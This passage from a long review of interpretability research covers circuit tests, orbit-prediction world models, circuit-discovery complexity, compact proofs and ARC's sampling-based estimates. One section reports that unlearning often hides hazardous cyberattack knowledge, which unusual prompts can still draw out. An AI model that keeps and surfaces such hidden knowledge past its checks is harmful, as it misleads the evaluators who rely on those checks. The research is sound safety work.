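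The study's test of which circuit is better also has limits. It measured agreement with the model while replacing activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, so the comparison circuit was also working in an artificial setting. A circuit can also give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses. The study therefore shows that a common score often disagrees with another reasonable test, but not how often researchers have identified the wrong mechanism.

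Both addition studies on open models relied partly on replacing activity with averages, though this does not mean their circuits are wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also predicted which neurons particular problems would depend on, and compared the damage from turning those neurons off with the effect of turning off others. But a faithfulness of 0.96 does not mean that an explanation is 96% complete, and it does not show what the neurons inside the circuit do with their inputs.

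### The argument from edge cases

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole project is misguided. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a short explanation were enough, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much simpler. They expect a short explanation to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

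They recommend studying models the way meteorologists study weather, starting from large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. Their preferred method is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. (The article describes this partly as the writers' own research.)

They also point to disappointing results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, partly because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. In more recent experiments, white-box tools failed to improve predictions of a model's behaviour.

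The neuron research of 2026 partly answers the argument about size. An explanation does not have to fit into one person's memory if AI agents can write and test descriptions of millions of neurons, and people can look up the ones they need. Cammarata also expects neurons to get easier to understand as more of them are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. That is plausible, but a list of descriptions does not explain any behaviour until somebody works out how the neurons act together. Combinations that nobody thought to examine could remain hidden.

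On edge cases, Hendrycks and Hiscott have the stronger argument. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and even their Colorado neuron has a rare second use connected with tornadoes. A small average increase in loss can also hide large increases in rare cases. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token and removing the weak activity raises it by 2.9%, the average increase is 0.058 nats. If that increase all fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats, and the probability the model assigns to the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. Nothing suggests that the damage is this concentrated, but the average alone is not enough to rule it out.

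The sceptics' conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the sceptics' view. But the neurons beat keyword search, needed no extra training, and steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

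Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model with hidden knowledge can fail every exam question on the subject and still produce the answers in response to some unusual prompt. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about edge cases like this, and looking at individual neurons helped to reveal this one.

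## Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

As with addition, researchers who study planetary motion know in advance what to look for, so they can test whether a model that predicts orbits well has found the law of gravity. Isaac Newton published that law in 1687, but astronomers before him had predicted orbits very well without it.

### Kepler's curves and Newton's forces

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. Anyone with enough past positions can fit the ellipse and continue along it. Newton explained the ellipses with a force. A planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with the force

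*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *G* is a constant. With this law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. If *x*ₜ is the planet's position relative to the star at step *t*, and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ − (*Gm*₂/*r*³) *x*ₜ Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. Take a circular orbit with *r* = 1, *Gm*₂ = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, in which the planet has just moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). The straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987). Subtracting 0.04 from the first coordinate for the star's pull gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). The planet's own mass does not appear in the formula, because the star pulls a heavier planet more strongly but the planet is also harder to move.

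For one planet and one star, the two approaches are equivalent. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) derives the orbits and the force from each other, and notes that the force was discovered from the orbits. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits therefore cannot show which approach a model uses. The approaches give different results on new problems, such as predicting a cannonball's flight or the size of the force itself.

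### A transformer trained on simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, leaving out the weak pull between planets. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, and the planets at most a thousandth of it. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, a week or six months apart. They divided each of the two coordinates into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

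On new solar systems, the model's *R*², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to output forces instead of positions. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true force vectors, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then took five random samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they call galaxies, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to each sample.

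| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

For comparison, they built an oracle, a simple program that is given the true positions, velocities and masses and predicts by copying from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

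Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which probably reads too much into the formulas. All five samples come from the same fine-tuned model, and three of the formulas do not contain the distance at all. With planets this light, the second formula is constant to about five decimal places. In the third and fourth, 1/*m*₁ runs from a thousand to ten million, so a tiny change in mass sends the sine through many full cycles. The search seems to have found no pattern and fitted noise instead. The formulas are therefore good evidence that the force predictions follow no simple law, but only weak evidence that the model has a separate law for each sample.

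The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit gives almost no information about that mass. The oracle was given the masses, while the transformer had to work them out from two labelled points per test system, which the researchers had added to its training data. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes the related point that a model that generates a wrong video may still have the law, because a law produces no motion by itself.

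Missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and the model still failed. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The search then returned *m*₁/e^*r*, which weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

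Three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did badly on a smaller version of the test. For each of five solar systems, they received 450 positions and ten true force values, without being told that the values were forces. Any of them could have written down Newton's law on request, so the test measured whether they would apply it without being asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

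### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test. They describe a world model as specifying a state for every input, where the state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe checks whether a model generalises according to the state when it learns from a few new examples. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the model's internal activity. The researchers make many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare the copies' predictions on other inputs.

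If there are finitely many states and the labels are 0 or 1, two measures are enough. Let *m*_D(*x*) be the prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. Then, averaging over datasets and pairs of inputs,

R-IB = P(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ have the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ have different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state by treating equivalent inputs alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states.

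Suppose that a frog sits on the first of two lily pads and calls out each move: left, right or stay. The state is the pad it ends up on. A careless model looks only at the first call, so it treats "right, left" as if the frog were still on pad 2. There are four ways to label the two pads, and after fine-tuning on each, the model predicts:

| Calls | True pad | Pad 1 = 0, pad 2 = 0 | Pad 1 = 0, pad 2 = 1 | Pad 1 = 1, pad 2 = 0 | Pad 1 = 1, pad 2 = 1 |
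|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs for pad 1 get the same prediction in two of the four columns, and the two inputs for pad 2 do in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Pairing each input for pad 1 with each input for pad 2 gives four pairs, which makes 16 comparisons across the four columns. The predictions differ in four of them, so D-IB is 0.25. A perfect model would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since half of the labellings give both pads the same label. A model that always predicted 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so both measures are necessary. In the published results, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

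Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers measured how similar the predictions for them were and compared that similarity with the oracle's. Across 100 small datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

### Lattices and Othello

The frog's pads are a small example of what Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. They trained five kinds of network on lattices with two to five positions, and on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each network learned to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its top prediction was always legal on the five-position lattice and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. The scores on the probe were much lower:

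| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks scored well on lattices with only two or three positions. The transformer was consistently the worst on lattices, perhaps because the other four carry a running summary from one step to the next, which suits tracking a position.

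In Othello, the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstruction often had some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the true board. This makes sense for a network that learned only to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the bias to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for the next token.

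Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models behave as if they rely on task-specific heuristics, similar to the rules of thumb other researchers found in language models' arithmetic. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls such a pattern fractured understanding, in which a model's competence consists of many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

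However, the probe does not detect everything the networks learned. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. But when both learned to predict which player had more discs on the board, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%, so the trained one had evidently learned something useful about the board that the two scores do not capture. Across networks, better scores were correlated with better results on new tasks of this kind, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

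### Seven thousand unrelated places

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Neighbouring bins are about 2 million kilometres apart, a small distance in a solar system. But each bin is a separate token, and a transformer starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

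The published model had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each coordinate from its token's numbers and got an *R*² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without exact positions, a model cannot calculate the distance between objects, which it needs to calculate the force.

In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

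1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At larger scales, extra data helped less, but cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a lot.

A poor map probably made the law harder to learn, though Liu and colleagues think it made learning the law impossible. The model with the poor map still predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have recovered them in some form. The researchers also accept that the map could be stored in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

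The obvious remedy, giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, worked less well than tokens when Vafa and colleagues tried it. Liu and colleagues explain that a model predicting a long path has to use its own predictions as inputs. Each small error makes the next input slightly unlike anything in training, and the errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit the problem because every prediction must fall in one of the bins.

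They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. This taught the model to return to the right path from a slightly wrong one. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and with it, models that used ordinary numbers beat those that used tokens at every dataset size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than the token models when there was a lot of data, which is the situation Vafa's team was in.

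### Two positions or a hundred

A good map and stable predictions were not enough to make the transformer Newtonian. Whether it became Newtonian depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force, and for the ellipse's length, its width, and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

| Positions the model can see | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the ellipse |
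|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the model has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, but enough to use the step-by-step formula. With a hundred, it can fit the whole ellipse. Between two and a hundred, its representations shifted gradually from those suited to the formula to those suited to fitting an ellipse.

The model with the longer context also predicted more accurately. The step-by-step formula magnifies errors. If both positions have independent errors of size *σ*, the straight-line part alone is off by √5*σ*, about 2.2*σ*. Fitting a curve to a hundred positions averages such errors out. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore favours Kepler's method here.

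This is good evidence that the failure came partly from design choices that engineers can change, but it does not show that a shorter context would have fixed the original model. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the data that Vafa's team used, the star's mass varied. A model cannot infer that mass from two positions, because it needs at least a third to calculate how strongly the path bends.

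The evidence for force-like representations also comes from linear probes, which cannot show that the model uses what they find. In *The Objective Decides*, for example, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a probe could read the pendulum's energy from it almost perfectly. But when they overwrote the energy signal with its value from another moment, the network's next prediction did not change accordingly (a correlation of −0.01). The result was similar for a planet's energy. A model is more likely to use force than energy, because the next position depends directly on force, but testing this requires overwriting the force signal.

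One could also test the models on a case where the two methods disagree, as the Clock and the Pizza do on 8 + 2. If something knocked a planet onto a new orbit, a model that works from the last two positions should follow the new path almost at once, while a model that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions should predict the wrong positions until most of the old ones have dropped out of its context.

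Other design changes have helped. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data about 31 real bodies in the solar system. They built in Newton's second and third laws, which relate force to acceleration and make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. One part of the network therefore had to represent force, and an adjustable number for each body had to represent its mass. Symbolic regression on the force part recovered the law of gravitation, and refitting the masses with that law gave nearly the true values. Changing the training goal can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned more accurate street maps when they also had to predict their own next internal state, although every version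 scored perfectly on the usual next-token test.

### Did fine-tuning erase the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. A linear probe on the frozen network predicted forces on new data with a correlation of 0.91. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance from the star harder to read from the network's activity. The fine-tuning data covered only stars of a single mass, which may have led the network to lose what it had learned about other cases.

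Their own recovery of the law is incomplete. The best formula from the frozen network contains the term 0.1/*r*², but also an extra part made of sines, and simpler candidate formulas had no 1/*r*² term. On our solar system, the probe did poorly for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and misjudged the strength of the force on Uranus by about 70%.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks predicted the next state well, and linear probes found almost no trace of the energy. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new examples.

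The two teams' results are compatible. A network can contain, while frozen, much of the information needed to calculate the force and still fail to build on it when trained on a few examples. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure how models adapt, which matters most to a scientist who wants to adapt one. But a bad result on their probe doesn't prove that the information was missing before that training.

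### Where nobody knows the law

Like other tests of behaviour, the inductive bias probe cannot identify a model's internal steps, so a low score does not show which step failed. Liu and colleagues found the distorted map only by examining the numbers inside the model.

Someone also has to propose a state for the probe to test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes problems with known answers as a test bed. If a way of training models works there, people can have more confidence in it "where we don't really know what the truth is". That seems a reasonable way to weed out bad methods, but the successes above relied on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. If they had chosen the context length by accuracy alone,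 they would have picked the longer one and got a Keplerian model. Lemos and colleagues knew to look for a force.

In a field such as protein folding, there may be no law as short as Newton's. If a search for one fails, the model may not have learned the law, the search may have failed to find it in the model, or the law may not exist. A successful search is easier to check, even if it finds a formula nobody had seen before. Scientists could compare the formula's accuracy with that of the network it came from, and test it on conditions far outside the training data. Lemos and colleagues found that their formula predicted the planets' motion more accurately than the network did.

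## Mathematical limits and measures of explanation

One reason a search for a short law can fail is that most possible functions have no short description. For example, ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so any yes-or-no function of them can be written as a table of 1,024 ones and zeros, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. A description at least 11 digits shorter than the table would have at most 1,013 digits, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings of ones and zeros that short. Fewer than one function in a thousand can therefore have such a description.

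Accurate models do not compute patternless functions like these. If the answers follow no pattern, knowing 1,023 of them gives no information about the last one, so no model could do better than guess on new cases. The regularity that an accurate model captures can have a description far shorter than the full table, but that description can still take billions of numbers, as the weights of a language model do.

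### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, gives another reason to expect trained models to be hard to explain. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run every step. Many of his examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its neighbours.

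Some cellular automata have shortcuts. In one, a row starts with a single black cell, and at every step a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. After 1,024 steps, only two cells are black, 1,024 places to either side of the start. The same pattern holds for every power of two, so the row at those steps can be predicted without running the earlier ones. Wolfram argues that many other rules are just as simple but have no such shortcut.

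To study training, he built grids in which each row is the next step of an automaton. Each position uses one of two rules, and the choice of rules stands in for a network's weights. Training means switching the rule at one random position and keeping the switch unless the result gets worse.

In one task, training easily produced a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A similar run with a target of 30 steps took 1,705 switches, of which 780 contributed to the final grid. Wolfram also trained grids to compute a simple function *f*(*x*), using the position of a black cell in the first row for *x* and in the last row for *f*(*x*). After 50,000 switches, a grid came close to computing the function.

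Different random switches led to different grids, most of which had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify and seemed to "happen to work". For the 50-step task, a person can easily build a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen position, but training usually did not produce it. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out pieces of naturally complicated behaviour that overlap with what the task requires. He expects people to find parts of a trained system that they can explain, but no "general narrative explanation" of what it does.

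### From cellular automata to trained networks

The grids are good evidence that training can succeed without producing anything that looks designed. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, partly because Wolfram judged the grids mainly by looking at them. The weights of the network that did clock arithmetic also looked arbitrary until researchers split them into waves. The grids may have no such hidden structure, but looking at them isn't enough to tell.

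Wolfram's tasks also required little generalization. The 50-step task has only one starting row, so any grid that works on that row solves the task. For the function, he could list every training input, because each was a row with a single black cell. Nothing in training favoured a rule that would extend to new cases. The clock-arithmetic network, by contrast, was nearly always right on pairs left out of its training.

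Whether people can understand a model's solution also depends on how the model was trained. Wolfram's method keeps any switch that does no harm, so pointless complications can build up. Weight decay, which the clock-arithmetic network relied on, discourages them. Wolfram reports that even in his own model, the 50-step kind of task has a very "mechanical" solution if training starts from a uniform grid and always makes the most helpful switch.

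Finally, if a process is irreducible, nothing can predict it faster than running it. But people rarely want an explanation of a trained network in order to predict its output faster, because the network has a fixed number of layers and usually runs quickly. They want to know what its answer depends on, and that can be short to describe even when the exact computation is long. For example, nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but we can predict its pressure from its temperature and volume.

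Still, language models do arithmetic with thousands of neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, which looks much more like Wolfram's grids than like a textbook procedure. His models are a reason not to assume that a readable mechanism exists, though they don't show that any particular network lacks one.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the time needed to answer exact questions about circuits grows with network size in plain layered networks of neurons. Their basic question is whether a network has a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input when all other neurons are removed. Checking one set is quick, but a network of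 only 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸ possible sets.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others quickly, but most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, every method will take impractically long on some large networks. The table lists several of the results.

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
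|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast method exists |
| A circuit that works on one input, with at least one neuron known to be essential | Fast method exists |
| A circuit of at most *u* neurons that works on one input | NP-complete |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of at most *u* neurons that works on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |

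Finding the smallest circuit is no easier in general for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues proved that standard kinds of approximation are also hard, so looking for a circuit close to the smallest size does not help either.

The fast method in the second row starts with the full network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. Restoring the last neuron removed gives a working circuit in which that neuron is known to be essential. This takes at most 60 tests for 60 neurons, but the circuit may still contain dozens of neurons it does not need.

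Many automatic methods for finding circuits work roughly this way, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of their defects. The circuits often include unnecessary parts, and a circuit that works on the tested inputs may fail on others.

The theorems are about the worst case, so they imply that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that trained networks are among them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes them easier to analyse, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Programs for other NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and researchers could translate some circuit questions into a form these programs accept. The theorems also require the circuit to reproduce the output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept an approximate match.

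### Many circuits for one behaviour

A researcher who finds a circuit may have found only one of many. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The task was XOR, which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes.

Researchers found 85 different circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. When they instead started with a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network that could carry it out, they found 159.

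One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are no, 1 when only one is yes, and 2 when both are yes. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as yes, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Either reading can be part of a correct account of a circuit that computes XOR, depending on how the researcher reads the other neurons.

The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. A network trained on images of handwritten digits also had more than one valid circuit.

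These experiments show that many candidates can meet the usual criteria for a good circuit. They do not prove that every network has incompatible explanations or that no stricter test could choose between them. XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs on which two explanations could disagree.

Some of the 45,500 combinations may be the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Researchers could at least use this standard to avoid counting the same explanation twice.

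Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If people want one only to predict and control a network, several may work equally well, and researchers then need a way to measure how well each one works.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation of a network by how much it helps to prove the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding, but takes a very long time. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs. An explanation is therefore better if it leads to a shorter proof, or to a higher guaranteed accuracy from a proof of the same length.

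Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention layer and no layers of neurons, and each started from different random weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

The networks solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the ratio were exactly that everywhere, the attention would be divided as follows:

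| List | Share of attention on 40 |
|---|---|
| 40, 20, 12, 5 | nearly 100% |
| 40, 38, 12, 5 | 92% |
| 40, 39, 12, 5 | 77% |
| 40, 39, 39, 39 | 53% |

Even in the last list, the hardest kind, 40 receives more attention than all the copies of 39 together. This suggests a shorter proof, because a network that is correct on the hardest lists should also be correct on the easier ones.

Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that the result can never be higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure its length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared three main types:

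| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the attention layer combines numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, lists.

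The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the attention layer takes a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the list 40, 39, 12, 5 if it is right on every list made from 40, 39 and 5, and every list made from 40, 12 and 5, with 40 the largest and 5 last. The number of cases is therefore on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the network's separate parts need calculating only once. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever the network fails on one of the simpler lists used to check it, even if the network gets the list itself right.

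For the sub-cubic proof, the researchers grouped together all numbers far enough below the largest and assumed the worst case for the whole group. They could do this only because they knew such numbers receive very little attention.

The strength of a proof's guarantee depends heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose two quantities both depend on the largest number in the list. For one value of that number they are 5 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 5, so their sum is always 5. A proof that minimizes each quantity separately gets a sum of 0, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimum. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee was 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

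They tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks and found a clear trade-off in which shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. They also counted how many values each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, because it treats each of the 64 output scores for every list as a separate fact. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic about 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, but the relationship was loose. Some of the most detailed strategies saved no operations at this size.

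The quality of the explanation also mattered among proofs of the same length. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, which is nearly but not exactly true. The closer this assumption was to the truth in a particular network, the higher the guarantee tended to be. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

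This measure has the advantage of giving no credit to a plausible but false explanation, since a proof based on it would fail or guarantee very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data, and judged compact proofs promising for similar reasons. They also point out that simplicity has several meanings. An explanation with few parts may take many words to state, and one that a short program could generate may still be hard for a person to follow. Simplicity can also mean that a proof uses few operations, but a short calculation is not necessarily easy to understand.

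A guarantee about average accuracy, such as a proof that the network is right on at least 95.3% of lists, does not identify the lists the network gets wrong. This matters if the rare cases that no simple rule covers are the dangerous ones.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the part of each network that had no apparent structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues could approximate each grid by one simple pattern plus a small remainder that looked like noise. The actual combined effect of these remainders is small, but a proof that does not multiply out the full grids has to allow for the remainders all adding up in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

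If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 point in random directions, their sum is typically about 1, but in the worst case, when they all point the same way, it is 100. If each of three layers inflates the worst case by this factor of 100, a proof that covers the worst case has to allow for an error a million times larger than the typical one.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up, and that the errors just happen not to line up. If so, even a researcher who has found all the structure in a large network may be unable to prove much about it. Gross and colleagues suggest looking for estimates that are right in typical cases instead of worst-case guarantees.

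### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety and funded the work on compact proofs, has built its research around estimates of this kind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses random sampling as the benchmark. To estimate a network's average output, people normally run it on *N* random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by *N*. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimate based on the network's structure can always be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

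More exactly, the principle applies to any network design. For any weights, there should be an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that a suitable estimating program can use. Given an error tolerance *ε*, the program has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/*ε*² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most *ε*² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling would achieve with that many inputs.
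- It is mechanistic, meaning that it derives the estimate from the structure of the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the program's estimate must never rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose that a network has about a million possible inputs, and that a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0. The program then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic program would estimate about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 outputs of 1 and keep the original estimate of 0 for the other inputs. The sampler is almost certainly much closer to the truth. The mechanistic program can match the sampler's accuracy only if the explanation shows why the output is always 1.

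The benefit comes when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a failure happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes around three million samples, while observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸. ARC aims to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which may be far too rare to show up in testing.

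To prevent an explanation from just stating the average, the full version of the principle gives the network a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The program has to estimate the average for whichever value is chosen. If there are enough possible values, the explanation can't fit all the answers.

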